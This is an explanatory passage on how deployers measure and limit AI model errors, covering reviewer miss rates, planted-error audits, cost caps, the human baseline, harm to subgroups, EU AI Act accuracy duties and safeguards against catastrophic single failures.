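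Real reviewers also miss things, especially rare ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Errors are similarly rare for people reviewing an accurate model, so a detection rate measured on a batch full of errors will overstate the share they catch in use.

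Deployers can measure how often reviewers catch a model's errors by planting known errors among ordinary outputs at a realistic frequency. If a reviewer finds 90 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 82% and 95%. The planted errors need to resemble the model's own, since a reviewer who notices every misspelling may accept a plausible false date.

The number of errors can also be estimated by having two reviewers read the same outputs independently. If the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 50, and 25 are the same, then the first caught half of the second's errors. This suggests that the first catches about half of all errors, so there are about 80, of which the two have found 65. But some errors are hard for everyone to spot, so the reviewers' lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low.

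### Limiting what an error can cost

Reducing the damage from each error is often easier than making errors rarer. If a mistaken payment could cost €1 million and a human check costs €20, Chow's rule allows payment without a check only when the chance of a mistake is at most 0.002%. By the rule of three, confirming an error rate that low would take about 150,000 trials without an error. If a spending limit and a waiting period reduce the cost of a mistake to €500, the chance of a mistake can be as high as 4%, and a few hundred trials can confirm that the error rate is below that.

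The same reasoning applies to an agent that deletes files or sends messages. It can move files to an archive that empties after a month, or write drafts for someone else to send. A person's approval is most useful just before a step that nobody can undo. If the agent asks for approval at every step, most requests will be harmless, and the person may stop reading them carefully.

### How much residual error is acceptable

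Whether a model's error rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Suppose a hospital's staff miss 10% of fractures on X-rays and a model would miss 5% of the same fractures. If the hospital sees 10,000 fractures a year, waiting a year for a better model means 500 more missed fractures than deploying this one now. The basic case for deploying a model with a known error rate is that the existing system makes errors too, and these harm people during the wait. The comparison should also include staff and model working together, which may do better than either alone if they tend to miss different fractures.

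Comparing error rates alone may still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose that out of 1,000 fractures the staff miss 100, all hairline cracks, while the model misses 45 hairline cracks and 5 broken hips. If a missed hip does 20 times as much harm as a missed crack, the model's 50 errors do 45% more harm than the staff's 100.

An improvement on average can also leave some people worse off. Suppose a model lowers the overall error rate from 3% to 2% but raises it from 3% to 20% for a group that makes up 5% of patients. A deployer who reports only the overall rate will not notice the harm to that group.

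Shared errors can concentrate harm in a similar way. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that a language model ranks highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model and the same job description, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate. Still, an applicant whom one model wrongly ranks low may have little chance of an interview elsewhere.

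The European Union's AI Act turns some of these considerations into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and to control those it cannot eliminate. The provider must then judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level and how it was measured in the instructions for use. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under safety laws, such as lifts.

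The Act accepts that some error will remain and sets no general limit on it. That seems sensible, since an error rate that is acceptable for a hiring tool may not be acceptable for a lift. But a declared accuracy of 95% is only an average. A buyer would also need to know which cases the provider tested, how the errors were distributed among groups of people, and how serious they were.

### When one failure is too many

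Comparing averages works when errors are frequent enough to count and small enough to recover from. Suppose a system earns €100 per use, but one error could cause a disaster costing €1 trillion. The system makes money on average only if disasters are rarer than one in 10 billion uses, and confirming that by testing would take about 30 billion trials without a disaster. Nobody could run that many, and conditions would change in the meantime. A million trials without a disaster would still be consistent with an expected loss of €3 million per use.

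There is a strong case for withholding a system whose first mistake would be a disaster, even if its estimated error rate is very low, because the estimate is far too uncertain to justify release. Monitoring after release works for a spam filter, which developers can correct after its first thousand mistakes, but it would not prevent that first disaster.

There are two ways to answer this argument. One is to show that the existing system is more likely to cause the same disaster, in which case withholding the new one is riskier. This requires evidence about the rare failures of both systems, and that evidence is usually missing. The other is to show that no error by the model can lead to the disaster. For example, a mechanical valve that limits the pressure in a chemical plant works the same way whatever the model controlling the pumps outputs. Engineers can test the valve separately, and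 the safety argument then depends on the valve's failure rate instead of the model's.
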